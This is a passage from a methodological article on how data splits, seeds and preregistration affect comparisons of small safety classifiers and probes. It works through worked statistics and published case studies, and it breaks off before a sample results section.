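In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) compared their Polish safety classifier, also called Baszta, with an existing one, Sójka. Both sort text into five overlapping categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The benchmark has 520 examples. The researchers tuned both classifiers' thresholds on the same calibration examples and evaluated both classifiers on the same test examples.

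Baszta had a significant lead (p = 0.011) in micro F1, which pools the decisions from all five categories. An earlier lead in macro F1, which gives each category equal weight, was an artifact of comparing a tuned classifier with an untuned one. The p-value doesn't account for variation from retraining Baszta or tuning the thresholds on other examples.

The benchmark also makes both measures hard to interpret. Since 97% of its examples involve crime, a program that flags every input as crime and nothing else scores 0.910 in micro F1. Macro F1 avoids this problem but depends heavily on rare categories. The vulgarity category has only four positive examples. A classifier that finds three of them without false alarms has an F1 of 0.86 in that category, and finding the fourth raises it to 1, which raises macro F1 by about 3 points. A different calibration/test split could easily change macro F1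 by that much.

Górski and colleagues disclose that they selected their best model on this same benchmark, which makes its score too favorable. They then tested both classifiers on four other public Polish benchmarks, and each scored higher on two. On a cyberbullying benchmark, Baszta scored 0.671 for detecting hate and Sójka scored 0.438. Sójka did better on a set of 23,539 examples labelled by whether moderators had removed them. These tests are more informative than another split of the original 520 examples would be, because they show that the better classifier depends on the source of the examples and on what the labels mean.

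The researchers rejected another candidate benchmark after finding 899 of its 900 examples in Baszta's training data. Splitting the benchmark with new seeds would not have exposed the overlap, because nearly every example in any test split would still have been in the training data.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that checks the actions of AI agents, such as sending a message or changing a file, before they happen. Its average accuracy on two benchmarks of individual actions was 84.8%, compared with 84.0% for the best earlier guard model tested. Repeating the evaluation would help to show whether this particular model's 0.8-point lead is real, which is a separate question from whether its training procedure reliably produces better models.

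Zheng and colleagues also introduce a training method that gives more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model is judging less accurately. They report that it reduced the gap in accuracy between the classes from 13.0 points with the standard method to 8.0. To find out whether it does this reliably, researchers have to train several models with each method, because repeating the evaluation of two finished models would not measure training instability.

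### How little evidence is direct

The studies that repeated part of an experiment changed different things:

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | The split seed, with ten divisions of each test dataset | The trained probes and the test examples as a whole |
| Qian and colleagues | The split seed, with two sets of five | The pool and the eleven attack methods |
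| Checkervarty | The draw of training examples and the generator prompt | The test examples |
| Larsen | The sampling seed | The prompts and the language models |

None of these studies retrained two competing safety classifiers on many splits of a few hundred examples and counted how often the winner changed. Natarajan and colleagues came closest to counting changes of winner, but they kept their probes fixed. Qian and colleagues used new training data, but only for one detector. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes with different seeds, but did so to select the best one.

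Beyer and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about small pools in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, arguing that small datasets are one of several sources of noise that can prevent fair comparisons. They study attacks on language models and defenses against them, so their argument is relevant but doesn't provide a noise floor for trained classifiers.

The missing experiment would take little compute for probes. Once a team has stored a model's activations, it can retrain two simple probes on hundreds of splits without running the language model again. It could follow the design that Eve and colleagues used for ordinary classifiers and draw many separate studies of 400 examples from a large public pool. Comparing the probes on several splits of each study would show how often a second split corrects the first and how often the worse probe scores higher on both.

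## Selecting among seeds, and fixing splits in advance

Small probes retrain so quickly that a team can easily try many splits, either to measure how much a result depends on the split or to find one that gives the result the team wanted.

### How choosing a split creates a lead

Suppose A and B are equally good, and the team tries several splits and publishes the one on which A does best. In the 400-prompt study, A's lead on one split has a standard error of 4.18 points, so its leads across splits vary around zero with that standard deviation. The largest of 10 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 10 splits therefore favors A by an average of 1.54 × 4.18 ≈ 6.4 points.

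Splits of one pool share prompts, which slightly reduces the lead that a search across seeds can find. The error they share moves all 10 leads together, so it doesn't widen the gaps between them. If the leads have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the average largest lead falls from 6.4 points to √(1 − 0.2) × 6.4 ≈ 5.7 points.

| Splits tried | Average best lead if splits are independent | Average best lead if they correlate at 0.2 | Chance that at least one independent split significantly favors A |
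|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.4 points | 2.1 points | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9 points | 4.4 points | 12% |
| 10 | 6.4 points | 5.8 points | 22% |
| 20 | 7.8 points | 7.0 points | 40% |
| 100 | 10.5 points | 9.4 points | 92% |

Even if two classifiers were equally good, a team that searched 100 splits could expect to find one in which one classifier led the other by about 10 points, as much as in the study's first split. A reader who sees only the published split can't tell whether the team searched for it or got it by luck. Only 6 of 1,000 split seeds matched or beat the tweet classifier's published precision. Either a search or luck could explain that result, and nothing in de Vos and Verberne's results shows that anyone searched.

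In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tried up to 10,000 training seeds for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. The scores did not vary much overall, but it was easy to find a seed that did far better or worse than the average. This is expected, since the best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, almost 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

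A team can select among seeds without deliberately searching for a good one. Suppose it reports the first split if A comes out ahead, but otherwise suspects an unlucky draw, changes the seed and reports the new result, whatever it is. If A and B are equally good, A's reported lead averages 1.7 points for independent splits, or 1.3 points with a correlation of 0.2, because the team replaces only disappointing results.

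Stopping after a good result has a similar effect. Suppose the team publishes after the first split if A's lead is significant, and otherwise runs a second split and tests the pooled lead. If the classifiers are equally good and the splits are independent, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes about 8%. The rate rises to about 14% if the team allows up to five splits and tests the pooled lead after each, and to about 19% with up to ten.

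A third way to select on results is to look for bugs only when a result is disappointing. If a team discards a split with a bad result because of a bug, but keeps a split with a good result without checking it, the team has selected on results, even if the bug was real and needed fixing.

### Selecting on validation data

Trying many training seeds is legitimate if the team chooses among them using one set of examples and reports the score on another. The team can then find a better classifier without also selecting for lucky test scores.

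Suppose the team trains 10 versions of A on the same data. Their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and noise in the validation scores, which differs from version to version, adds a standard deviation of 4 points. The validation scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 points, and the best-scoring version scores about 6.9 points above the average version. Only 2²/(2² + 4²), or a fifth, of that advantage is real. Publishing the validation score would be a mistake because the winner is truly only about 1.4 points better than average, which is the advantage the team would find on average with a separate test set.

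Kramár and colleagues used this kind of selection for their Gemini probes. They report that probes, especially nonlinear ones, vary a lot with their initial weights, and that training many and selecting among them produced probes that did better on both the validation and test data. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They also tested for nine kinds of error but had validation data for only two of them, false alarms on short harmless prompts and missed short attacks. The selection therefore could not favor a probe for fitting the particular long prompts or jailbreaks in the test data.

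The comparison also has to give both classifiers the same number of attempts. If the team picks the best of 10 versions of A but trains B only once, some of A's lead comes from the extra attempts.

Validation examples also have to be new to the classifier. Nandakishore tested this in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), which studies a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about workplace records and gives a probability for each option. The calibration error on held-out cases (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.087 when Nandakishore adjusted the model's confidence using examples from its training data, and 0.024 when the examples were ones the model had not trained on.

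Choosing a split seed is harder to justify than choosing a training seed. Both affect the classifier that the team can deploy, but the split seed also determines which examples will test it.

Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Switchcraft*. Their router is a small classifier that chooses which of eight language models should handle a request that involves tools, such as placing an order. They trained it with 20 seeds, each changing both the initial weights and the data split, and reported the test result for the seed with the best validation accuracy. This selection did not inflate the result, since the chosen seed scored 78.27% on its test set, slightly below the 78.30% average over all 20 seeds. Choosing by test score would have given 78.99%.

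The changing test sets do make the paper's comparison of router designs harder to interpret. A version built on a larger text encoder, DeBERTa, scored 78.58% with its chosen seed, compared with 78.27% for the standard router, but its test set was easier. The best single language model, which was not retrained, scored 76.17% on that set instead of 75.63%. Measured against that model, DeBERTa's lead was 2.4 points and the standard router's was 2.6. Over all 20 seeds, DeBERTa had the lower average. Agarwal and colleagues treat the encoders as equivalent, which fits these figures. They also compare the standard router with the best single model on every seed's own test set. The router won all 20 times by at least 1.43 points, which is much stronger evidence than the result from one selected seed.

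### What a seed should control

Many programs use a single seed for everything, so when the score changes, nobody can tell whether the training or the data caused it.

Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *DriveDNA*, encountered this with a dataset of everyday car journeys. They tested whether information about a driver's past behavior helps a model predict how that driver's car will move next, and measured the gain in nats, a unit of log-likelihood. A gain of 1.16 nats means the model gave roughly three times as much probability to what actually happened, while a gain of 0.07 nats means it gave about 7% more.

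At first, one seed controlled both training and the choice of evaluation journeys. Wang and colleagues then fixed the evaluation journeys and reran the same three training seeds.

| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation split changes with the seed | 1.16 nats | 0.05 nats | 0.67 nats | 0.56 nats |
| Evaluation split fixed | 0.07 nats | 0.07 nats | 0.17 nats | 0.06 nats |

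The same model produced the gain of 1.16 nats and later scored 0.07, so the difference came entirely from the evaluation journeys. A few journeys can dominate the average because some likelihoods are extreme. Wang and colleagues now fix every evaluation split and let the seed affect only training.

Their rule removes the confusion, but it doesn't show that 0.07 nats is closer to the truth than 1.16. Randomly changing the split adds noise to a result but doesn't raise it on average. The fixed split is also only one draw, and its result happens to be close to the lowest of the three earlier ones. If Wang and colleagues had fixed the split that gave 1.16, their three training seeds might have agreed closely on a large gain.

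Resampling the drivers gives a better idea of the uncertainty. For a related prediction model with larger gains, Wang and colleagues found an average gain of 2.4 nats across 80 unseen drivers, with a 95% interval from about zero to 4.7. The gain was positive for only 55% of the drivers.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, deliberately ran both designs in a study of which training images a neural network forgets, meaning that it classifies them correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. They trained two types of network on retinal scans and on photographs of birds. In one design, ten seeds shared a single split and changed only the training. In the other, each of three seeds also produced a new split.

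Because the split was fixed, they could test whether forgetting depends on the image or varies by chance between training runs. Two runs of the same type of network ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. The correlations were lower between two different types of network trained on the same images, at 0.30 for the scans and 0.19 for the birds. If each run had used a new split, differences in the training data would have made the comparison harder to interpret.

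Daga and Ramu used the changing splits to check whether an image's error early in one run predicts how often another run forgets it. It did, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43, even though the runs had partly different training sets. They had to match images by identity rather than by position, because image number 50 in one training set is usually not image number 50 in the next. A safety team that compares errors across splits has to match its prompts the same way.

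Advice to fix the split and advice to vary it therefore answer different questions:

| Question | Data split | Training seed |
|---|---|---|
| Would training again on these examples give the same result? | Fixed | Varied |
| Does the result depend on which examples are in training and testing? | Varied | Fixed or varied |
| How much of the variation comes from each? | Several splits | Several seeds on each split |

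The last design costs more runs but separates the two sources. Let σₛ² be the variance between splits and σₜ² the variance between training seeds on one split. With m splits and r training seeds on each, the variance of the average lead is

σₛ²/m + σₜ²/(mr),

plus the part that the shared pool contributes, which no number of splits can remove. More training seeds shrink only the second term. If σₛ is 4 points and σₜ is 2, then 12 runs on one split leave a standard error of 4.0 points. Three training seeds on each of four splits give 2.1 points, and 12 splits with one training seed each give 1.3. A team that only wants a precise average should spend its runs on new splits. If it also wants to know its training noise, it can repeat the training on a few of them.

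Classifiers with a threshold require another split of the data, between the examples that set the threshold and those that test it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured how many it flagged after the developer replaced the underlying language model. With 1,000 harmless prompts, this threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so it depends heavily on about ten prompts.

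Shire and Kim therefore kept the trained probes fixed and redrew this division 1,000 times. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose 17-fold on average, with increases from 10-fold to 33-fold across the middle 95% of divisions. They also report the result for the original division. The rate rose sharply in nearly every division, but the size of the increase varied so much that a figure from a single division would have been misleadingly exact.

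### Generating the splits in advance

Pre-generated splits make it possible to vary the data without choosing among the results. The team creates several splits, stores them, and treats each one as fixed from then on. For the 400-prompt study, the procedure has eight steps:

1. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates. Comparing exact text will miss prompts that differ only in capital letters, spacing or a few words.
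2. Group related prompts, such as rewordings of one jailbreak or turns from one conversation, and always put a whole group on the same side of a split.
3. Fix the list of split seeds, the random number generator and the software version. Seeds with an obvious origin, such as the numbers 1 to 10, leave less room for suspicion than a single unexplained 41616.
4. Generate every split and store the list of prompts in each part. Compute a hash of each list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list.
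5. Write down the measure, the number of splits and the criterion for success. Include rules for missing answers and failed runs.
6. Deposit the plan and the hashes somewhere that the team can't change them, before training on any of the splits.
7. Run every split, even if the first few seem to settle the matter.
8. Report every split, with the average and any departures from the plan.

The stored lists matter because a seed alone may not reproduce a split. If someone sorts the pool differently or a software update changes the shuffling routine, the same seed can produce a different split.

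Grouping needs care even when the groups seem obvious. Daga and Ramu had 2,064 retinal scans from 820 patients, and one patient appeared under two diagnoses. Grouping by patient and diagnosis together would have allowed that patient's scans in both the training and test sets, so they grouped by patient alone. Their program also checked that no patient appeared in both sets. Keeping groups whole makes the parts of a split slightly uneven in size, and their training sets ranged from 1,428 to 1,474 scans.

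Daga and Ramu also estimated how ignoring the groups would have changed their results. When they split by image, as is common, 76% to 78% of the test scans came from patients who also had scans in training. Yet accuracy was only 0.3 points higher for one type of network and 0.5 points higher for the other, less than the variation between runs. A measure that gives rare diagnoses equal weight was slightly lower. They call the comparison only indicative because it used an older version of their program and the rare diagnoses were distributed differently in the two kinds of split. Still, it shows that a large overlap need not produce a large error. A team can't know beforehand how large the error will be, and a classifier that memorizes the wording of a jailbreak could gain much more from overlap.

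Nandakishore's study followed most of the eight steps for one split. It divided 400 test cases into 200 for adjusting the model's confidence and 200 for evaluation. Each case had five questions about the same record, so the split kept all five together. Nandakishore fixed the generator, the seed 20260926 (the date of the plan), the hashed lists of cases, the fitting methods, and a family of 24 statistical tests. Two of the tests could not run because the study dropped an external dataset. The paper reports them as not executed and keeps the family at 24.

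Following a rule fixed in advance, Nandakishore chose isotonic regression from several methods of correcting the model's confidence. This flexible method overfitted and failed its test on the held-out cases, while a simpler correction with one adjustable number reduced the calibration error from 0.204 to 0.037. Without a plan, it would have been natural to publish only the simpler method. Nandakishore reports both and records the hypothesis about the chosen method as unsupported, which is a good reason to trust the other results.

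The study's weakness is that it fixed only one division of those 400 cases. Nine more would have shown whether the flexible method fails in general or only on that division, and corrections like these take very little computation.

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, set out a stricter plan but have no results from it yet. Their tool, Tantular Cyber, scans software for security flaws and uses a small language model to explain what it finds. The plan covers the first attempt to improve those explanations. It splits the data by case file, because several findings can come from one file, and records the hash of each part in every run. The program blocks any run that touches held-out cases during development. An evaluator independent of the person proposing the change holds those cases and sets the remaining thresholds before any results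 exist. The plan requires at least three seeds for each version, rules out early stopping, and requires an inconclusive result to be reported as inconclusive.

Several of these rules come from the team's own mistakes. Ghifiardi and Rachman published that 57% of the explanations cited only code that the model had seen. They later found that they could not reproduce the figure because they had not kept the individual outputs and had recorded the software version only at the end of the run. In another test, the program that served the models replaced some model files partway through. Hashes of the splits would not have revealed either problem, so a team should also store its outputs and record the exact version of each model.

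The criterion also has to cover missing answers. In their case, a shorter prompt seemed to raise the share of well-supported explanations from 56% to 72%, but that calculation left out 8 of 80 cases in which the model had cited no code. Counting those cases as failures lowered the figure to 65%. When a safety classifier sometimes returns no verdict, a team must likewise choose whether to exclude those cases or count them as failures, and choosing after seeing the results can change the lead by several points.

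### Limits of stored splits

A hash shows that a list hasn't changed since the team computed the hash, but not that nobody looked at the test examples or tried other lists first. If the team keeps the record itself, readers also have to trust the date, because the owner of a code repository can rewrite its history. Shire and Kim explain that "registered" in their paper means a dated entry in their own repository, not a filing with a public registry, and they point out where the entry did not come before the result. They also report all 137 entries, including the failed predictions.

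Researchers can see test results early for innocent reasons. Before writing the plan, Nandakishore had already run the model on all 400 test cases to check its published accuracy, and the paper labels that part retrospective. The later split was a new division of the same cases, so what Nandakishore had learned about the model's performance could have shaped the choice of hypotheses. Both seeing overall scores and tuning a classifier on individual errors compromise the test data, though seeing overall scores does less damage.

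Near-duplicates can also end up in different parts of a split despite a careful procedure. Shire and Kim kept their training, calibration and evaluation prompts apart by identifier and exact text, and in the second phase of the study they kept whole clusters of near-duplicates together. They still found eight pairs in different parts that were identical except for capitals and spacing, three of them between training and evaluation. With thousands of prompts in each part, three pairs hardly matter, but three leaked prompts in a test set of 80 could raise accuracy by almost 4 points.

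The same paper shows how overlap can enter through a field that nobody checked. Before fine-tuning a model on public conversations, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples whose opening prompt appeared in one of their stored splits, but some of the remaining conversations contained evaluation prompts in later turns. Agarwal and colleagues held out an entire benchmark to test their router on unfamiliar data, but found that about a quarter of its records repeated text from a dataset they had used in training. The router still matched the best single language model on the other records, so the overlap doesn't account for the result.

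Exposure from earlier work on a pool is the hardest kind to undo. Shire and Kim could not use one of their two datasets in the second phase because too few of its harmless prompts were left unused after the first. Small pools run out much sooner. After one split of the 400-prompt study, every prompt has been in either the training set or the test set. If the team then redesigns A by studying its mistakes, a second split has a new seed but no new prompts, even if the team stored that split before starting. The second set of splits for the jailbreak detector had the same limitation.

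The usual safeguard is to set some examples aside before any development. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, chose their settings on development requests, fixed them before using separate test requests, and treated results from reused requests as exploratory. In the 400-prompt study, the team could set aside 80 prompts and generate its splits from the remaining 320, each with 256 for training and 64 for testing. The standard error of the lead from one split would rise from 4.2 to about 4.7 points, but the team could test its final classifiers once on prompts it had not used to design them.

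## Reporting an effect found in only one split

A team that runs every stored split will sometimes find that A's lead meets the criterion in one split and misses it in another. Published examples of exactly this are rare. The four studies below retested their first results on a new region, new seeds or a differently trained model, not on a second split of the same pool. One is about road crashes, another is about robot-style planning, and none compares safety classifiers. In each, the researchers had to decide how to word their claim after a retest conflicted with the first result or left it unsettled.

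### Four published retests

Patel (2026), in *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction*, tested eleven design choices for a neural network that predicts which London road segments will have crashes. The score is the percentage of each day's crashes that fall on the 20% of segments with the highest predicted risk. All eleven choices had a significant effect in one borough. Four of the effects replicated in a retest, and these seven did not:

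| Design choice | First borough | Retest | Patel's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger hidden layers | +1.46 | −9.97 | Failed |
| Combining several architectures | +1.79 | p = 0.55 | Failed |
| Weight decay | +2.53 | −0.60 | Failed |
| 13 input features instead of 35 | −0.99 | −4.08, then +0.77 | Failed (sign reversal) |
| Adding the class of road | −6.87 | +2.25 | Failed (sign reversal) |
| Interaction of architecture and crash history | +25.04 | Opposite sign | Failed (sign reversal) |
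| Scaling features by rank | +5.80 | −39.70 | Failed (sign reversal) |

Changing the training seed alone moves this network's score by about 4 points. None of the four effects smaller than that replicated, and Patel concludes that a small effect is reliable evidence against replication, but that large effects can also fail to replicate. The text mentions two larger effects that failed, but the table contains a third, the interaction of +25.04.

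None of the four small effects replicated, but four are too few to support a general rule. If half of all such effects replicated, all four would still fail to replicate one time in 16. Four of the seven larger effects replicated, but the difference between 0 of 4 and 4 of 7 is not significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.19).

The effects of larger hidden layers and weight decay also changed sign, although this isn't in their labels. The labels also omit which retest figures come from a second borough alone and which come from all 18 test periods across three boroughs.

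A report that an effect replicated should specify whether its direction, its size, or both replicated. When Patel repeated a comparison of two architectures with five seeds instead of one, the better architecture in each borough stayed the same, but the size of its lead changed, falling from 18.53 to 9.55 points in Lambeth and rising from 8.01 to 13.57 in Westminster.

The second case involves an AI agent that saves its answers as notes and consults them later, so its mistakes can lead to more mistakes. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started the agent with nine false notes out of ten and ran it for 150 steps, using five language models and three seeds. The share of false notes fell below a third in 8 of the 15 runs and ended above a half in the other 7. With 44 seeds, it fell below a third in 39 of the 220 runs, ended above a half in 173, and was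 in between in the other 8.

Chen and colleagues now list the even balance among the explanations their data refuted. They still report that runs tend towards one extreme or the other, but describe the middle as sparse rather than empty. Splitting the claim this way is good practice because the retest overturned one part and only weakened the other.

The first balance was also much less certain than 15 runs would suggest. The five models shared each seed and tended to end up the same way. The researchers estimate that this cuts the information in a pooled figure by a factor of 3.75, so the 15 runs carried about as much information as four independent ones. In the first set, 47% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 79% later. The first rate is three standard errors below the later one if the 15 runs are treated as independent, but only about 1.6 if they are counted as four.

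The third case concerns LeWorldModel, which learns to predict how its surroundings will change and uses the predictions to plan. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt it for a simple environment of two rooms joined by a door. A preregistered test measured whether the planner reaches goals in its own room more often than goals in the other room, using 110 pairs of goals matched for distance.

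| Model tested | Same room | Other room | Difference (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trained model | 79.1% | 40.0% | +39.1 points (27.2 to 51.0) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Same model, with the scale of its actions corrected | 74.5% | 61.8% | +12.7 points (0.5 to 24.9) | 0.054 |
| Second trained model | 14.5% | 20.9% | −6.4 points (−16.4 to 3.7) | 0.25 |

Singh keeps the first result as registered but treats it as a fact about one trained model, not about the method. Singh says the last row rules out the 20-point effect that the study was designed to detect but does not establish a reversal, and the interval supports both statements. The first and last differences are also clearly inconsistent, since they are 45.5 points apart, or 5.7 standard errors if the two results are independent.

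Singh also warns that the second model reached only 17.7% of its goals overall, so the gap between rooms could not have exceeded 35.4 points even if every success had been in the same room. The original 39.1-point gap therefore could not have recurred, regardless of how well the model planned around walls. A 20-point gap was still possible, so the narrower claim is the appropriate one.

In the fourth case, the retest agreed with the first result but did not settle the question. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, trained a language model across a trusted computer and an untrusted one. ("Split" here refers to the model, not the data.) The trusted computer hid its real data among decoys, but the signals it returned during training revealed which rows were decoys in all 4,096 frames examined for each of nine seeds.

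The researchers then measured text recovery as an attacker's gain in accuracy over always guessing the most common token. Every seed showed a gain, from 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points. The pooled gain was 0.92 points, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.09, which includes the 1-point threshold for a privacy failure. Politis and Pappas write that they cannot distinguish the pooled gain from the threshold at this sample size.

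The leak replicated in all nine seeds, but whether it exceeds 1 point remains unsettled. Seven seeds gave estimates below 1 point and two gave estimates above it, so a study with one seed could have found either result. (The formal test uses an upper confidence bound instead of the estimate, so a system can fail it with an estimated gain of less than 1 point.) More seeds would narrow the interval for the average gain, but single runs would still give estimates both above and below 1 point, because the true gain itself seems to vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.23 points.

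### What to report for every split

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) is closer to the 400-prompt study because it uses five seeded splits of one pool of 500 questions. It tests a program that rewrites an AI agent's instructions to help the agent answer questions about long chat histories. Accuracy on held-out questions rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in four splits and by 1 point in the other. Two of the five gains were statistically significant on their own.

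The paper treats the results for each split as the main evidence. It also gives a pooled count of changed answers, but calls this descriptive because all the splits come from the same pool. For one split, it notes that the p-value does not account for the four successive revisions that produced the result. The program accepted any revision that did not lower accuracy on the held-out questions. Nakajima attributes the weak fifth split to this rule and proposes a stricter one.

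That rule also slightly weakens the evidence from the other four splits. The reported gains appear to be measured on the same held-out questions that the program used to accept revisions. If so, a negative result was nearly impossible, and five gains out of five are weaker evidence than they seem.

For a study with two or more planned splits, a complete report contains:

1. The estimate and 95% interval for every split, with its split seed and any failed runs.
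2. The criterion for success, and whether the team fixed it before the first split, between splits or after the last.
3. The number of examples that the test sets share, and the number that were in training in one split and in testing in the other.
4. The difference between the splits' estimates, with its own interval.
5. The pooled estimate, with an interval that allows for the overlap.
6. A label for each effect, if the criterion applies to single splits.

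The criterion is easier to defend if it includes a minimum effect size that matters in practice. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) describes a method that looks for pairs of variables with a joint effect on a prediction and keeps a pair only if two separately trained models reproduce it. An analyst can base the minimum on the application. In motor insurance, for example, a pair might have to change the predicted claim rate by about 1% to be worth including. For two safety classifiers, the minimum could be the smallest lead that would justify replacing B with A.

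The difference in item 4 should be between one split and another, not between one split and an average that includes it. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) gives the arithmetic for 309 ultrasound frames, 103 of which produced a public score and 206 a private score that was not used in any decision. If the public and private effects differ by d, the public effect differs from the average over all frames by 2d/3. With two splits of equal size, the difference from the average is d/2. In the 400-prompt study, A's first lead is 8.75 points above its second but only about 4.4 above the pooled lead, so a team that reported the smaller gap would make its splits look twice as consistent as they are.

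The same paper shows how to estimate a noise floor from a history of such gaps. If each frame contributes variance s², the public effect has variance s²/103 and the gap has variance s²(1/103 + 1/206), which is 1.5 times as large. The standard error of a public effect is therefore √(2/3), or about 0.82, times the standard deviation of the gaps. A team that has tried many changes on a development set and a separate test set can use this method to estimate the noise in its development scores. The estimate is rough because the gaps also include real differences between the two sets and the bias from keeping changes that did well on the development set.

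With dozens of splits, a count is easier to read than a list, but it is also easy to misinterpret. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the difference in error between two models that predict patients' survival, using 100 splits for each of three applications. The new method gave narrower bounds than the older one in every split. But at one setting of its assumptions, the bounds favored the candidate model in only 30 of the 100 splits for the first application, 11 for the second and 8 for the third.

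The paper describes these counts as a measure of sensitivity to how the data were divided, not as independent validation studies. Qian and colleagues similarly caution that their second set of jailbreak splits is not a preregistered confirmatory study. A count of 30 in 100 does not mean that the candidate has a 30% chance of being better. Nor does it mean that the other 70 splits favored its rival, since bounds that include zero favor neither model.

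### Three labels and their limits

A label tells readers quickly what a team is prepared to claim. Three cover the cases in which at least one split met the criterion:

| Label | When it applies | What the team can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | The effect met the criterion in every planned split, or in the number fixed beforehand | The effect holds across splits of this pool |
| Unreplicated | The effect met the criterion in one planned split but not in another | Neither that the effect is present nor that it is absent |
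| Contradicted | The second result gives good evidence of the opposite effect, or rules out an effect as large as the one first claimed | The first claim was wrong in direction or in size, whichever applies |

The label "contradicted" takes precedence over "unreplicated" when both fit. An effect that didn't meet the criterion in any split needs no label, and its estimate goes in the table.

The third label needs the most care. Singh's last result contradicts the size of the first effect for the second trained model, but not its direction. A result can fairly easily rule out the first estimate, and there may still be a smaller effect in the same direction. Clear contradictions should be rare among random splits of one pool, so finding one is a reason to check for unstable training or related prompts before drawing any conclusion about A and B.

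No widely used standard appears to define these terms. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its 2025 checklist to specify their data splits and to say which sources of variability their error bars capture, such as the train/test split. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organizations to document their test sets and to attach measures of uncertainty to performance results. Neither document specifies how many splits to use or what to call an effect that appears in only one of them.

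Researchers therefore choose their own words. Patel uses "failed" for results ranging from a nonsignificant average to a swing of 45 points. Chen and colleagues grade their claims with terms including "withdrawn", "failed" and "undecidable". Politis and Pappas call an effect "detected" when the lower end of its interval is above zero, and separately consider whether it exceeds the privacy threshold. Any of these terms can work if the paper defines it first.

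Statisticians have good reason to dislike labels, because a label discards information that an estimate keeps. In the middle row of Singh's results, the interval just excludes zero but the exact p-value is just above 0.05, so the label would depend on the choice of test. In the 400-prompt study, the interval for A's lead in the second split runs from −7.6 to 10.1 points. If the upper end were 0.2 points lower, the interval would exclude the 10-point lead from the first split, and the label would change from "unreplicated" to "contradicted" on almost identical data.

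For random splits of one pool, this objection is strong enough that the pooled estimate should come first. A team that judges effects only by the pooled lead doesn't need the labels. They are useful when a study has dozens of effects and the team committed in advance to judging each one split by split, because the labels then determine which effects reach the abstract, so the team can't choose them after seeing the results.

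In their plan for Tantular Cyber, Ghifiardi and Rachman grade each change to the program, and the grade determines how the change can be used. A change is "Strict" and can become the default if the lower confidence bound on its benefit exceeds a minimum and it passes every other check. It is "Relaxed" if only the estimate exceeds the minimum, and users can choose to switch it on. Any other change is "Soft" and stays in research. Strict and Relaxed changes must also go through a second, differently constructed test set before approval. This matters most for the Relaxed grade, which would otherwise let through many changes whose estimates are high by chance.

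*The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, arguing that replicability is not a fixed property of a result. One of its examples is Many Labs 4, a psychology project that repeated an earlier experiment in many laboratories. The original study kept all its participants and compared four treatments with a control, while the replications excluded some participants and compared only one treatment with a control. The theory under test specified almost none of these conditions, so a different outcome could not show whether the original finding was wrong.

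This criticism applies fully to a retest in another London borough or on another trained model. It is weaker for two stored splits that use the same code, measure and criterion and differ only in which prompts were assigned to each. Even there, a label describes an effect's result under one procedure, so the label should always include the procedure. For example, "unreplicated across two splits of one pool" is much more informative than "unreplicated".

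More data often confirms effects that were first reported as unreplicated, though some readers will take "unreplicated" to mean "false". On a set of motor insurance policies, the method in *Beyond Interaction Scores* confirmed 6.6 pairs of variables on average when each model had 20,000 policies and 12 pairs when each had 184,000. Most of the pairs confirmed with the smaller samples were also confirmed with the larger ones. The smaller study would have left around half of the pairs found in the larger one unconfirmed, mainly those with the weakest effects.

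With three seeds, Chen and colleagues' prediction of which language models would end up with mostly false notes had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, and with 44 seeds the predicted order was exactly right. Another of their predictors started at 0.98 but fell to between 0.31 and 0.80 with more seeds. The first three seeds gave no way to tell which of the two would be more accurate as seeds were added.

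The best way to keep readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence of no effect is to print the range of effects consistent with the data next to the label "unreplicated". "Failed to replicate" is a worse label because it encourages that mistake.

### The 400-prompt study, written up

Suppose that the team stored both splits and fixed its criterion before training, and that the two test sets share 16 prompts, the number expected by chance. The results section could then read:

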